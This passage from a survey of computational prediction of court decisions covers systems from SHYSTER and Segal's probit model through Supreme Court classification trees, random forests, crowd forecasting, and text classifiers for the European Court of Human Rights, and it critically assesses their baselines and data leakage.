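An attribute that never varies gets an infinite weight. In all ten leading cases, the accused had taken no reasonable steps to avoid the infringement, so p is 0 for that attribute, and a new defendant who did take such steps would be infinitely far from every precedent. SHYSTER would then rely on a hypothetical case that the expert had written to represent an ideal defence, and predict that there was no authorization. This is probably good legal advice, but it comes from the expert's understanding of the law rather than from a comparison with decided cases.

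SHYSTER agreed with the courts in all four real copyright cases that Popple tested it on. Guessing between two equally likely outcomes would get all four right about 6% of the time, so this is encouraging but weak evidence. Popple later tested the program in four areas of law and judged it exceptionally good at predicting results and fairly good at choosing cases for its arguments.

### Segal's probabilities

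SHYSTER predicts a result but does not give its probability. Jeffrey Segal, an American political scientist, had already used probit, a method that gives probabilities. In *Predicting Supreme Court Cases Probabilistically* (1983), he applied it to 123 US Supreme Court decisions on searches and seizures from the early 1960s to 1981. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and courts generally may not admit evidence that the police obtained through one. Ulmer had tried to predict decisions on the same subject from nineteen cases.

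Probit begins with a weighted sum, as the older formulas did, and converts it into a probability with the bell curve. The probability that the Court finds the search reasonable is the share of the area under the curve to the left of the sum. A sum of 0 means 50%, a sum of 1 means 84% and a sum of −1 means 16%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the actual decisions as probable as possible.

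The constant in Segal's main model was 1.34. A search of the defendant's home lowered the score by 2.31, compared with a search of a place where the defendant had no property interest. A full search lowered it by 0.77, compared with a brief stop or frisk, and a warrant raised it by 0.95. Segal also added 0.16 for each justice appointed by Presidents Nixon and Ford since 1969, up to five, because he expected these justices to favour the police. The following example applies these weights to an invented search, with all other variables at zero.

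| Full search of the defendant's home | Score | Chance that the Court upholds it |
|---|---|---|
| No warrant, before the new appointments | 1.34 − 2.31 − 0.77 = −1.74 | 4% |
| Warrant, before the new appointments | −1.74 + 0.95 = −0.79 | 21% |
| Warrant, after all five appointments | −0.79 + 0.80 = 0.01 | 50% |

The same warrant changes the probability by 17 percentage points in this example, but by 33 points in a case that would otherwise be evenly balanced. This is sensible, because a warrant should matter most when the Court could go either way. It is also sensible that no sum can produce a probability above 100% or below zero. The table also shows that five new justices helped the police nearly as much as a warrant did, an effect of the Court's membership that Kort's formula had ignored.

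Segal's model classified 76% of the decisions correctly. The Court had upheld 54% of the searches, so always predicting that it would uphold the search would have produced about twice as many errors. Most weights had the sign and relative size that the Court's doctrine would suggest. Homes had the most protection, then businesses, cars and people's clothing and bodies. Segal (1984), a journal article with the same title, concludes that the decisions were much more orderly than they had seemed to legal scholars, one of whom had called them "a mess".

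The 76% measures how well the model fits the cases used to estimate its weights. Segal also tested it on seven decisions from the Court's next term. It got six right and missed a 5–4 decision against the government about a confession that followed an unlawful arrest. The government won five of the seven cases, so always predicting a government win would have got only one fewer right.

Segal used only variables whose values could be known before the Supreme Court released its opinion. Schubert's earlier study had included, as one of its facts, whether the Court itself found "probable cause", meaning good grounds for the search. Segal objected that nobody knows this until the day of the decision. He also argued that it may not even be a cause of the decision, since a justice who has already decided to uphold a search may then find probable cause to justify it. He instead used the share of lower-court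 judges who had found probable cause.

The replacement's weight was −0.32, which has the wrong sign and is statistically indistinguishable from zero, even though probable cause is perhaps the most basic requirement of a lawful search. Segal blamed his measure, probably correctly. But the result also suggests that earlier formulas got some of their accuracy from information no forecaster would have had.

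The same model did less well on individual justices. It classified 90% of William Rehnquist's votes correctly, but Rehnquist voted for the government 90% of the time, so always predicting a vote for the government would have done as well. The data were also too sparse to estimate some of the weights reliably. Thurgood Marshall had voted for the defendant in all nine cases in which the police seized evidence after an arrest that the lower court considered unlawful. With such a record, making the weight more negative always improves the probit model's fit, and the program stopped at −35.34, with a standard error of nearly 12,000. One vote against the defendant in the next such case could have moved the weight much closer to zero.

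### Arguing from factors

A lawyer told that a client has a 21% chance of winning will want to know what to argue. Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO to answer this question for American trade-secret law, which protects businesses' confidential information from theft. According to Popple, HYPO had a collection of thirty cases, some of them hypothetical.

HYPO represents each case by dimensions, which are facts that can strengthen or weaken one side's position by degrees. One dimension is how widely the plaintiff business has disclosed its own secret, and its claim is weaker the more people it has told. HYPO looks for precedents that share at least one dimension with the new dispute and ranks them without numerical weights. One precedent is "more on point" than another if it shares with the new dispute every dimension that the other does, plus at least one more.

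The program then generates an argument in three steps. Suppose a company sues a former employee for taking a recipe. The employee had signed a confidentiality agreement, but the company had shown the recipe to visitors.

1. For the company, HYPO cites a precedent in which the employee had signed a similar agreement and the company won.
2. For the employee, it points out that the company in that precedent had told nobody its secret. It then cites another case in which the company had told outsiders and lost.
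3. For the company again, it replies that there was no confidentiality agreement in the case the employee cited.

A related program, CATO, used this model to teach law students how to argue from precedents. It replaced dimensions with factors, each of which is either present or absent and always favours the same side. For example, "The plaintiff disclosed its secret to outsiders" favours the defendant, however many outsiders there were. Both HYPO and CATO laid out the arguments but left the user to choose a winner.

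Stefanie Brüninghaus and Ashley adapted this approach to prediction in a program called Issue-Based Prediction, or IBP. Brüninghaus and Ashley (2003) gave it what they call a weak model of trade-secret law. The model contains the issues that a claim can raise and the way they fit together, but no rule that settles an issue. Roughly, the plaintiff must show that the information was a trade secret and that the defendant misappropriated it, and each of these requirements has parts of its own. The program works as follows:

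1. It receives the factors in the new case and uses the model to identify which issues they raise.
2. If all the factors on an issue favour the same side, it finds for that side on the issue.
3. If the factors conflict, it looks at how past cases with those factors came out.
4. It uses the model to combine the findings on the issues into a prediction.

Suppose the employee in the recipe dispute had also copied the company's files. That factor favours the company on misappropriation, and nothing on that issue favours the employee. On secrecy, the agreement favours the company but the disclosure to visitors favours the employee, so IBP checks past cases in which both factors were present. If companies usually lost those cases, IBP predicts that the employee will win even though two of the three factors favour the company, because information that is not secret cannot be a trade secret. Unlike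 a weighted sum, IBP does not allow strong evidence of copying to make up for a lack of secrecy.

In experiments on a collection of past cases, IBP predicted better than either its weak model or the precedents alone. It was also more accurate than the standard learning algorithms that Brüninghaus and Ashley compared it with. Some of these were inductive, deriving general rules from examples, and others were instance-based, like Mackaay and Robillard's method. A likely reason is that IBP's model specifies which factors to weigh against each other. A learning algorithm has to infer this from case outcomes, which is difficult with a small collection of trade-secret cases.

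### What the coder contributed

All these programs began with facts that a person had coded. De Mulder and Combrink-Kuiters (1996) called predicting verdicts from coded facts "extremely time consuming", because a researcher must select the cases, list potentially important factors and go through every case. More sophisticated programs made coding harder. Karl Branting's GREBE, a program on workers' compensation in Texas, represented a case as a network of linked events and concepts. Popple quotes Branting as admitting that representing a new case might be harder than solving its legal problems. Popple had kept SHYSTER's yes-or-no attributes simple partly for this reason.

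Brüninghaus and Ashley, in *Toward Adding Knowledge to Learning Algorithms for Indexing Legal Cases*, also blamed the cost of coding for slowing the development of case-based programs. They therefore built SMILE, a program that learned to find factors in text. This is difficult because people can describe the same factor in very different words. "Smith showed Jones the plans" and "Acme gave its supplier the recipe" may both mean that the plaintiff disclosed its secret, but they share almost no words. SMILE did better when it replaced the names in each case with roles such as "plaintiff" and used some grammatical analysis.

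Brüninghaus and Ashley then connected the two programs, so that SMILE identified factors in a short summary of the facts and passed them to IBP. *Automatically classifying case texts and predicting outcomes* (2009) describes IBP's own results as "quite strong" and SMILE's as "much weaker". Together they had "some success" in predicting and explaining outcomes. As far as the researchers knew, no earlier program could reason from the text of a legal case in this way, but the results were clearly worse than IBP's with factors coded by a human.

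Both versions used the same method of prediction, so the drop must have come from the factors. A missing factor can reverse a prediction. If SMILE misses the visitors in the recipe dispute, the conflict over secrecy disappears, IBP never checks the past cases on it, and the prediction switches to the company. The program's high accuracy had therefore depended heavily on the human coder, who read a long and untidy account of a dispute and decided which legal categories it fitted. This is much of what a lawyer does with a new case.

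Anne Gardner, an early researcher on artificial intelligence and law, had seen this problem in statistical programs in the 1980s. She listed three difficulties: separating facts from legal conclusions, working out what the judges believed had happened, and deciding which facts to include. Popple answered that these difficulties affect any program that handles case law, and that knowing how to overcome them is part of a lawyer's expertise. This is true, but it means that the expertise is in the coder as much as in the program. For example, one of SHYSTER's seven questions is whether the accused took "reasonable steps" to avoid the infringement. The user has to answer it, and doing so may be the hardest part of the case.

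The coder may also know who won, and even a careful coder may then settle doubtful entries in the winner's favour without noticing. People normally code old cases from the court's opinion, where the choice of facts already hints at the result. Segal's rule about timing reduces the risk, because a lower court makes its finding before the Supreme Court rules. A stricter test would have someone code the facts from the parties' documents without knowing the result. We cannot tell from the published accuracy figures how much difference this would have made.

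These programs gave reasons that a lawyer could use, which many later text classifiers could not do. SHYSTER produced a written opinion that named the nearest precedents for each result and set out their similarities and differences. IBP could show which issue determined its prediction. Tyree thought the reasons might be useful to a professional "even if the predictions were always wrong", since a lawyer must prepare arguments whatever the odds. Popple thought this understated the value of prediction.

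SHYSTER's reasons also call for some caution, because it chooses precedents by calculating distances but leaves the calculations out of its opinion and presents the result as an ordinary legal argument. It writes that the similarities to precedents outweigh the differences for the result it predicts, and writes the reverse for every other result. If one heavily weighted attribute changed, it could write an equally fluent opinion for the losing side. A lawyer who disagreed would learn more from checking the answers to the seven questions than from rereading the argument.

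## Predicting the votes of US Supreme Court justices, 2002 to 2019

SHYSTER and IBP depended on a person to decide, for example, whether a defendant had taken reasonable steps. In 2002 four American researchers tried to predict US Supreme Court decisions from facts that take much less legal judgment to identify, such as which court had ruled before and what kind of party was appealing. Their model relied on how each justice had voted in earlier cases of the same general type. It had no information about the precedents, the wording of the statute or the events behind the dispute.

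Kort had ignored the identity of the justices, and Segal's main model had accounted only for the number of recent Republican appointees. The new model made a separate prediction for each justice. This is worth trying on the Supreme Court because it chooses its own cases and tends to take difficult ones with respectable arguments on both sides. A justice's general outlook can affect the vote more in such cases than in a routine appeal.

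### The Supreme Court Forecasting Project

The Supreme Court Forecasting Project set out to predict every case argued in the term that began in October 2002. Its four members, two law professors and two political scientists, described it in two articles: Ruger, Kim and colleagues (2004), *The supreme court forecasting project*, and Martin, Quinn and colleagues (2004), *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*. They posted their forecasts on a public website before oral argument, the hearing at which the justices question the lawyers for both sides. The same nine justices had sat together since 1994, and the 628 cases they had already decided formed the training set. The model used six features:

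- the circuit that the case came from (the United States has thirteen federal appeal courts, known as circuits)
- the issue area, such as civil rights or economic activity
- the type of petitioner, the party that wants the lower court's decision overturned
- the type of respondent, the party defending that decision
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner argued that a law or practice was unconstitutional

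The team chose these features because they were available and plausibly related to the votes, not because of a theory. They coded the issue area and the direction of the lower court's decision from the petitioner's brief, an argument written before the hearing, so the result could not have influenced either feature.

The model consisted of classification trees. A classification tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a prediction. To build one, a program tries many ways of splitting the training cases in two and keeps the split that best separates the different votes. It then splits each group the same way. A question low in the tree applies only to the cases that reach it, so a tree, like Lawlor's Boolean rules, can capture combinations of facts that a weighted sum can't.

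The tree for Justice Sandra Day O'Connor begins with whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative. If it was liberal, the tree predicts that she will vote to reverse it. If it was conservative and came from the Second, Third, District of Columbia or Federal Circuit, the tree predicts a vote to affirm. For conservative decisions from other circuits, the prediction depends on whether the respondent is the United States and sometimes on the subject of the case.

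Two University of Michigan cases, decided on the same day, show the limits of this method. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, the lower court had allowed the law school to consider race in admissions. This counts as a liberal decision, so the tree predicted that O'Connor would vote to reverse, but she wrote the opinion upholding the policy. The tree also predicted that she would vote to reverse in *Gratz v. Bollinger*, about undergraduate admissions, and was correct. No tree using these six features could have predicted both votes correctly, because all six were the same in both cases.

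The full model had eleven trees and worked as follows:

1. One tree predicts whether the Court will be unanimous for the liberal side, and another whether it will be unanimous for the conservative side. If exactly one of them says yes, that is the forecast.
2. Otherwise, nine more trees, one for each justice, predict a liberal or a conservative vote.
3. The program compares each predicted vote with the lower court's decision. A liberal vote on a conservative decision, for example, counts as a vote to reverse.
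4. The majority of the predicted votes gives the predicted outcome.

Some justices' trees also used the predicted votes of other justices. In *What's Law Got to Do With It?* (2004), the law professor Suzanna Sherry found that the predictions for Justices Ginsburg, Breyer and Souter depended heavily on O'Connor's predicted vote, and those for Rehnquist, Kennedy and Thomas on Antonin Scalia's. A wrong prediction for O'Connor could therefore cause wrong predictions for three other justices.

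Sherry was more troubled by the circuits. The circuits grouped together in O'Connor's and Scalia's trees seemed to have nothing in common, either in their politics or in the quality of their work. Martin and colleagues thought that O'Connor's pattern probably came from the way the Court selects its cases, and warned against reading the trees as explanations of why justices vote as they do. The groupings could also be due to luck, since there are 4,095 ways to divide thirteen circuits into two groups, and some will fit past votes well by accident. The team reduced this risk by choosing the trees that predicted best on cases outside the training data.

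### The model against the experts

The team also recruited 83 legal experts: 71 academics and 12 appellate lawyers. Thirty-eight had clerked for a Supreme Court justice. According to the project's website at Washington University in St. Louis, the team planned to have three specialists in the relevant field forecast each case. The experts received the lower court's opinion and references to the briefs, and they could consult anything else they liked. Those assigned the same case did not discuss their forecasts. Like the model, the experts had to choose "affirm" or "reverse" for the Court and for each justice before oral argument.

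The Court heard argument in 76 cases. The team left out eight, which the Court had dismissed, decided by a tied vote, or resolved too ambiguously to code. They left out one more from the analysis of votes.

| Correct forecasts | Model | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Case outcomes | 51 of 68 (75.0%) | 101 of 171 (59.1%) |
| Justices' votes | 400 of 600 (66.7%) | 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%) |

The model was much better at predicting outcomes even though it was no better at predicting votes. This is possible because some votes matter more than others. Suppose five justices, A to E, vote to reverse, and four, F to I, vote to affirm. A forecaster who is wrong only about E gets eight of the nine votes right but wrongly predicts that the Court will affirm by 5–4. Another forecaster, who wrongly expects A and B to affirm and F and G to reverse, gets only five votes right, but his four mistakes cancel out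 and he correctly predicts a reversal.

In 2002 O'Connor was often in E's position. Jackson and Vignarajah (2004), in *Nine Justices, Ten Years*, found that she had been in the majority in more than three-quarters of the Court's 5–4 decisions over the previous decade. The experts predicted her votes less accurately than any other justice's. In cases on economic activity, they got 56% of her votes right, while the model got 87%. The experts did best with the most liberal and most conservative justices, whose votes less often decide a close case.

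The model also sometimes got several votes wrong in a single case. *Breuer v. Jim's Concrete* was a technical dispute about moving a lawsuit from state to federal court. All three experts correctly predicted that the Court would affirm unanimously, whereas the model predicted a 5–4 reversal, which counted as five wrong votes but only one wrong case. The model generally did badly on cases about the powers of courts. In the eight such cases, it predicted just one of Ginsburg's votes correctly, while the experts were right about her 95% of the time. These cases probably depended on the wording of a statute or on a precedent, which the experts had read and the model had no access to.

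The experts' 59% is an average over individual forecasts. When Martin and colleagues took the majority view among the experts on each case, it was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21. In the other seven, only two experts had answered and they disagreed. Without those seven, the experts' score rises to 66%. If the ties are settled the way the team estimated a third expert would have settled them, the model's remaining lead could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the model beat a single expert is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it beat three experts together.

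There are other reasons for caution. The team did not report a majority baseline. Over the 35 terms to 2015, the Court reversed in 63% of cases, so anyone who answered "reverse" every time would probably have beaten the average expert too. The team had fixed the method in advance, but some of the scored forecasts were corrections, posted after they found a bug in the code that turned the trees into forecasts. The sample was also small. With 51 correct answers in 68 cases, the model's long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 85%, even if the Court never changed.

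### Random forests over two centuries

O'Connor and Rehnquist had both left the Court by early 2006, and a tree built to predict O'Connor's votes was no use for predicting her successor's. In *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman aimed for a model that would work in any term with any set of justices.

The model was a random forest, which combines many classification trees. A single tree is unstable because changing a few training cases can alter its first question and everything below it. In a random forest, the program builds each tree from a random sample of the training cases, using only a random selection of features, so that the trees make different mistakes. It then averages their predictions. If three trees were each right 70% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be right 78% of the time. Real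 trees share much of their data, so they tend to make some of the same mistakes and the gain is smaller.

The data came from the Supreme Court Database, in which specialists have coded cases back to 1791. The features included the justice, the parties, the lower court, the issue and the Court's reason for taking the case. The researchers calculated others from past votes, such as how often each justice had voted to reverse, how often each had dissented, and how far each one's usual politics were from the lower court's decision. They turned each possible value of a category into a yes-or-no feature, so the thirteen reasons for taking a case became thirteen features. By 2015 the program had about 1,500 features and nearly 250,000 past votes to learn from.

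To predict the cases of the 1950 term, the program could use only votes from earlier terms, so a decision in December could not help to predict a case in January of the same term. It then added the 1950 votes to its training data and predicted 1951. The program repeated this temporal split for almost every term from 1816 to 2015. In most years it kept the old forest and added five new trees, but it could start a new forest when a justice joined or left.

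The forest correctly predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 outcomes and 71.9% of more than 240,000 votes. Always answering "reverse" would have been right in 40% of the cases, because the Court affirmed more often than it reversed for most of its history. A more demanding baseline predicts whichever result was more common over the previous ten years. It got 67.5% of outcomes and 66.2% of votes right, so the forest gained 2.7 percentage points on outcomes and 5.7 on votes. Going by the paper's recall figures, however, the forest's accuracy on votes was closer to 70%, which would make the gain on votes about four points. But the researchers chose the ten-year period because it worked nearly as well as any other over the whole two centuries. A real forecaster could not have known that in 1816, so this baseline is harder to beat than one that could have been used at the time.

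These gains are smaller than the project's sixteen-point lead over the experts, but the evidence for them is stronger. The margin of error from chance is about half a percentage point for 28,000 cases, compared with about ten points for 68. A single term may also happen to contain many cases that the model predicts well. Over two hundred terms, there were wars, the Court's workload changed and every seat changed hands many times, so a method that depended on one stable group of nine justices would have failed visibly.

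The forest's average performance over the two centuries of the long test is a poor guide to how well it works on the present Court. It had trouble beating the ten-year baseline until after the Civil War, then beat it fairly consistently for more than a century. Its advantage over both that baseline and the rule of always answering "reverse" shrank again after John Roberts became Chief Justice in 2005. Stiglitz (2026) reran the forest on the 2024 term in *The Predictable Court*, and it got 75% of the outcomes right, compared with 73% for always answering "reverse".

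The 2002 test was better in one respect, because Ruger's team committed to a method before the Court had ruled, whereas Katz, Bommarito and Blackman worked with decisions that were already known. Katz and his colleagues compared random forests with other kinds of model on these data and preferred the one that did best. With so many cases, this probably didn't raise the score much.

Some of the features may also leak information about the outcome. One is the time between oral argument and the decision, which helps prediction because the fastest decisions are nearly always unanimous. The researchers argued that a forecaster could update this number while waiting for the ruling. That is true, but as Stiglitz points out, the delay is a kind of leakage if the aim is to forecast as soon as the argument ends. Coders also enter some of the database's features, such as the issue area, after the Court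 has ruled, whereas the 2002 team took theirs from the petitioner's brief.

### Boosted trees and oral argument

Kaufman, Kraft and Sen (2019), in *Improving Supreme Court Forecasting Using Boosted Decision Trees*, used the content of oral argument. Justices use the hearing to gather information and stake out positions, so their questions may show which way they are leaning. The researchers turned the transcripts into 55 features and combined them with the usual facts about each case. One of their example trees splits cases by whether Justice Kennedy spoke frequently.

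Their method, AdaBoost, builds its trees one after another. All cases count equally for the first tree. The cases it gets wrong count for more in building the second, and the program repeats this many times. The final prediction is a vote in which more accurate trees have more weight. A random forest averages out the mistakes of trees built separately, while boosting directs each new tree at the mistakes that remain. This works well when many features each help only a little. But some of the cases that the trees keep getting wrong are simply odd, and a program that concentrates on them can overfit.

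Always predicting that the petitioner would win was right in 68.0% of the cases since 2000, which the researchers used as their baseline. They trained and tested the boosted trees on cases from 2005 to 2015, with these results:

| Features | Accuracy | Difference from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the case | 60.6% | −7.4 points |
| Oral argument | 72.5% | +4.5 points |
| Both | 74.0% | +6.1 points |

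The full model would predict about five more cases correctly than the baseline in a term of 80, though Kaufman and colleagues put the figure at seven. Nearly all of this advantage came from the oral argument. With only the facts about the case, none of the models they tried beat the baseline, which is consistent with the random forest's decline under Roberts. A lawyer deciding whether to appeal has only those facts, since the argument takes place months later.

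The full model's accuracy also varied with the vote margin. It was 66% on 5–4 decisions, four points above the baseline for those cases, and 73% on 6–3 decisions, thirteen points above theirs. Nobody knows the margin in advance, so a user can't tell which figure applies to a pending case.

Kaufman and colleagues measured accuracy by tenfold cross-validation. They divided the cases at random into ten groups, trained the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. A random split lets the model learn from cases decided after the ones it predicts. Elena Kagan, for example, joined the Court in 2010. A forecaster in her first months would have had hardly any record of how her questions related to the results, but the model could learn this from her later years and apply it to her first cases.

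Cases from the same term also share circumstances. Stiglitz mentions the public mood, relations among the justices and the executive's attitude to the Court. If one of these shifts the results in a particular year, a randomly split training set already reflects the shift. The baseline gains nothing from this because it does not learn from the data, so the random split probably exaggerates the six-point advantage. Only a temporal split of the same cases would show by how much. The 74% also does not show that boosting is better than the random forest, whose 70% comes from a harder test on a different period.

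### FantasySCOTUS and the crowd

The experts of 2002 did better when the team combined their forecasts. FantasySCOTUS, an online game that began in 2009, made it possible to try this with thousands of people. Anyone can join for free, and players earn points for each justice's vote they predict correctly. The top prize has ranged from a golden gavel to $10,000. Players can change their forecasts up to the day of the decision, including after oral argument.

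Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017), in *Crowdsourcing accurately and robustly predicts Supreme Court decisions*, analysed more than 600,000 predictions made by 7,284 people on 425 cases over the six terms from 2011 to 2016. Most people took part for a single term, and only six people took part in all six terms.

The simplest way to combine the forecasts is to give every player one vote and take the majority's prediction. This got 66.4% of the outcomes right, compared with 64.6% for always predicting "reverse", a difference of about eight cases in six years. Following whichever player had the best record so far did slightly worse, at 65.7%, because someone who has predicted one or two cases can have a perfect record by luck. Requiring the top player to have predicted at least five cases raised accuracy to 72.8%.

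The best method predicted 80.8% of the outcomes correctly. It used the 22 most accurate players among those who had predicted at least five cases. Each player's weight was proportional to e^(−0.1 × rank), so the first-ranked player counted for about twice as much as the eighth and eight times as much as the twenty-second. For each case, the method used only the players' records from before the decision.

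But Katz and colleagues had tried 277,201 combinations of rules and were reporting the best one. Nobody could have known in 2011 that 22 players would work best. The average across all the combinations was about 74%, a fairer estimate of what someone choosing a method in advance could have expected. Only eight combinations failed to beat the baseline on outcomes, and starting with about ten players who had each predicted at least ten cases gave good results. The result therefore doesn't depend on a lucky choice of rule, although the combinations aren't independent tests, because they all use the same players and cases.

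Most of the improvement came from identifying good forecasters, since the whole crowd with equal votes barely beat the baseline. Identifying them requires a record of past forecasts, which the 2002 experts lacked because each was asked for no more than three. The players also had more information than those experts, who had to answer before oral argument. The crowd's higher scores, including the 76% of outcomes it got right in the 2024 term, therefore don't show that amateurs are better than law professors at the same task.

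## Word-count classifiers and the European Court of Human Rights, 2016 to 2020

The models of the US Supreme Court depended on people who had coded thousands of cases by hand. Few other courts have such a database, but many publish their judgments online, and a program can count the words in a judgment without anyone reading it. The European Court of Human Rights suited this approach because its judgments are free to download, many are in English, and they follow a fixed order: the procedure, the facts, the law and finally the ruling. The new classifiers predicted the outcome directly from the words, whereas Brüninghaus and Ashley's SMILE had searched texts for legal factors, which another program then used to make the prediction.

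### From words to a prediction

The usual starting point is a "bag of words", a list of how often each word occurs in a text, regardless of order. A program that counts only single words cannot distinguish "the police beat the applicant" from "the applicant beat the police". Counting sequences of two, three or four words, called n-grams, preserves a little of the order.

Raw counts give too much importance to words that occur in every judgment. A common correction is TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", which raises the score of words that few documents contain. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling (2020), in *Using machine learning to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, used this version:

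TF-IDF = (occurrences in the document / words in the document) × (log(N / n) + 1)

N is the number of documents in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word.

A linear support vector machine (SVM) multiplies each score by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant. It predicts "violation" if the total is positive and "no violation" if it is negative. In this invented example, a prisoner's case is 1,000 words long, the collection has 1,000 cases, and the logarithm is base 10.

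| Word | Times in the text | Cases containing it | TF-IDF | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| overcrowding | 5 | 10 | 0.005 × 3 = 0.015 | +200 | +3.0 |
| sentence | 4 | 100 | 0.004 × 2 = 0.008 | −150 | −1.2 |
| applicant | 20 | 1,000 | 0.020 × 1 = 0.020 | +5 | +0.1 |

With a constant of −0.5, the total is 1.4, so the program predicts a violation. Without the references to overcrowding, the total would be −1.6 and the program would predict no violation.

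This is a weighted sum like Kort's, and Fisher's objection applies to it too, since many different sets of weights can fit the same decided cases. But the SVM has a rule for choosing among them. If the cases are points on a graph, the SVM picks the line between violations and non-violations that leaves the widest gap to the nearest cases on each side. A new case that differs only slightly from an old one will probably fall on the same side of the line. Often no line separates the cases perfectly, so the researcher also sets a penalty for errors, which controls how many are allowed in exchange for a wider gap. With 2,000 n-grams the graph has 2,000 dimensions, but the method is the same.

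### The 2016 study

In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights*, Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues (2016) applied this method to 584 cases: 250 under Article 3 (torture and inhuman treatment), 80 under Article 6 (fair trials) and 254 under Article 8 (private and family life). For each article, they took every case with the rarer outcome and an equal number chosen at random from the rest. Half the cases were therefore violations, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

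They removed the ruling itself and very common words such as "the", then recorded the frequencies of the 2,000 most common n-grams. They also grouped n-grams that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 "topics" per article. One topic contained "prison", "food", "overcrowding" and "visit", for example. Topics reduce 2,000 features to 30, which makes overfitting less likely when there are only a few hundred cases. The researchers trained a separate SVM for each article and tested it by tenfold cross-validation. Aletras and colleagues reported these averages over the three articles:

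| Text given to the SVM | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Procedure | 73% |
| Circumstances (the story behind the complaint) | 76% |
| Relevant law (mostly national law) | 73% |
| Law (the legal arguments) | 62% |
| All sections | 75% |
| Topics | 78% |
| Topics and circumstances | 79% |

The circumstances gave the most accurate predictions of any single section. The 79% average gives each article equal weight, although Article 6, with the highest score (84%), had by far the fewest cases. If every case counts equally, the average is between 77% and 78%. The circumstances scored 76% and the full text 75%, a difference too small to mean much with 584 cases.

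Aletras and colleagues thought the difference between the circumstances and the law section was more interesting. It seemed to give some support to legal realism, the view that judges in hard cases respond mainly to the facts and less to legal rules. But 360 of the 584 cases had no separate law section, so for most cases the program had no text to work with. The researchers mentioned this and explained that the section is missing when the Court finds a complaint inadmissible, which counts as a non-violation. Only 292 cases were non-violations, though, so at least 68 violation cases must also have lacked the section, perhaps because the program that divided up the judgments failed to find it. The 62% is therefore very weak evidence of how much legal arguments matter to judges.

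Some of the topics make legal sense. Poor prison conditions pointed towards a violation of Article 3, and long prison sentences pointed away from one, in line with the Court's case law. Another topic, about killings, correctly pointed away from a violation, but for a technical reason. In those cases the Court usually concentrated on the right to life, under Article 2, and seldom examined Article 3 separately.

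The topic with the largest weight towards a violation of Article 3 is more worrying, because its words include "damage", "compensation", "claimed" and "pecuniary", which are typical of the compensation section of a judgment. The Court awards compensation only after it has found a violation. If the topics drew on that section, the program was partly detecting the result, even though the researchers had removed the ruling.

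### The "AI judge"

The press reported that a machine could now do a judge's job. International Business Times' *New Artificial Intelligence 'judge' can predict the outcome of human rights trials* was fairly typical. TechRadar's *Who needs human judges?* said in its headline that AI "can now rule on court cases", although the article noted that nobody was suggesting that AI should replace judges. The software relied on the frequency of words, but Global Legal Post's *Robot 'judge' with ability to predict trial outcomes developed at UCL* said it could "weigh moral and ethical questions of right and wrong".

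The researchers' claims were more modest. Aletras told Penn Today, "We don't see AI replacing judges or lawyers", and suggested the method could find patterns in cases and pick out likely violations. His co-author Vasileios Lampos said they would ideally have tested it on the applications that people send to the Court, but had no access to them. In their paper, the researchers treat judgments as a crude substitute for applications, and claim only that the approach could predict outcomes if the two kinds of text are similar enough.

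Aletras and colleagues admitted that the Court might describe the facts in a way that suits its decision. They gave three reasons why this might not matter much: the Court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established, it has to sound impartial, and the parties rarely dispute its account. These arguments are reasonable but don't replace a test on documents from before the decision. Like the journalists, the researchers and their university went further than the evidence. Aletras and colleagues wrote that their models "can reliably predict" the Court's decisions, and the university's announcement in Penn Today called the method the first to forecast the outcomes of a major international court.

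### More cases and a harder test

Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling could not reproduce the 2016 results and consistently got lower scores with the same methods. They therefore built a new dataset from every suitable English-language case they could download from the Court's website in September 2017. They trained separate SVMs for nine articles on a total of 3,132 cases, counting a case more than once if it involved several articles. For Articles 3, 6 and 8 they had 1,942 cases, more than three times as many as the earlier study. They also balanced the outcomes, but left out the law section because it sometimes states the verdict.

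Accuracy averaged 75%, ranging from 61% for Article 10 (freedom of expression) to 83% for Article 11 (freedom of assembly) and Article 13 (the right to an effective remedy). The researchers suggested that articles covering many different kinds of dispute are harder to predict.

The high score for Article 11 is doubtful, however. There were only 64 cases, and the researchers had used them to choose among 4,320 combinations of settings for each of five selections of text. With so many attempts, some combination was likely to fit 64 cases well by luck. The researchers also tested the model on 89 violation cases left over from balancing. It identified only 66% of these, compared with 88% of the violations in cross-validation. Scores for articles with more cases generally dropped less on this test, and the average over all nine articles was 74%.

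These tests all mixed cases from different years. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021) criticises the 2016 study for the same thing, since training on earlier years and testing on later ones is more realistic. Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling tried such a temporal split on the three articles with the most cases. They also ran a mixed-year test with as many training cases as the models trained up to 2013, to check that any drop in performance was not just due to having less data.

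| Training and test cases | Article 3 | Article 6 | Article 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed years | 78% | 78% | 72% | 76% |
| Up to 2013, tested on 2014–2015 | 72% | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Up to 2013, tested on 2016–2017 | 70% | 63% | 64% | 66% |
| Up to 2005, tested on 2016–2017 | 69% | 59% | 46% | 58% |

The model was eight to ten percentage points less accurate at predicting later cases than in tests that mixed cases from different years, which removed about a third of its advantage over guessing. Changes in the disputes probably explain part of the drop. Article 8, for example, protects people's correspondence, which has changed a good deal in forty years. The mixed-year scores were probably also higher because some test cases were nearly identical to complaints in the training data.

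The effect of the ten-year gap is less certain. The model trained up to 2005 used only 144 Article 8 cases, compared with 350 for the model trained up to 2013, and the researchers tested both on 56 cases. A score of 46% on so few cases is consistent with guessing, but we can't tell from it how much of the decline came from changes in the law and how much from the smaller training set.

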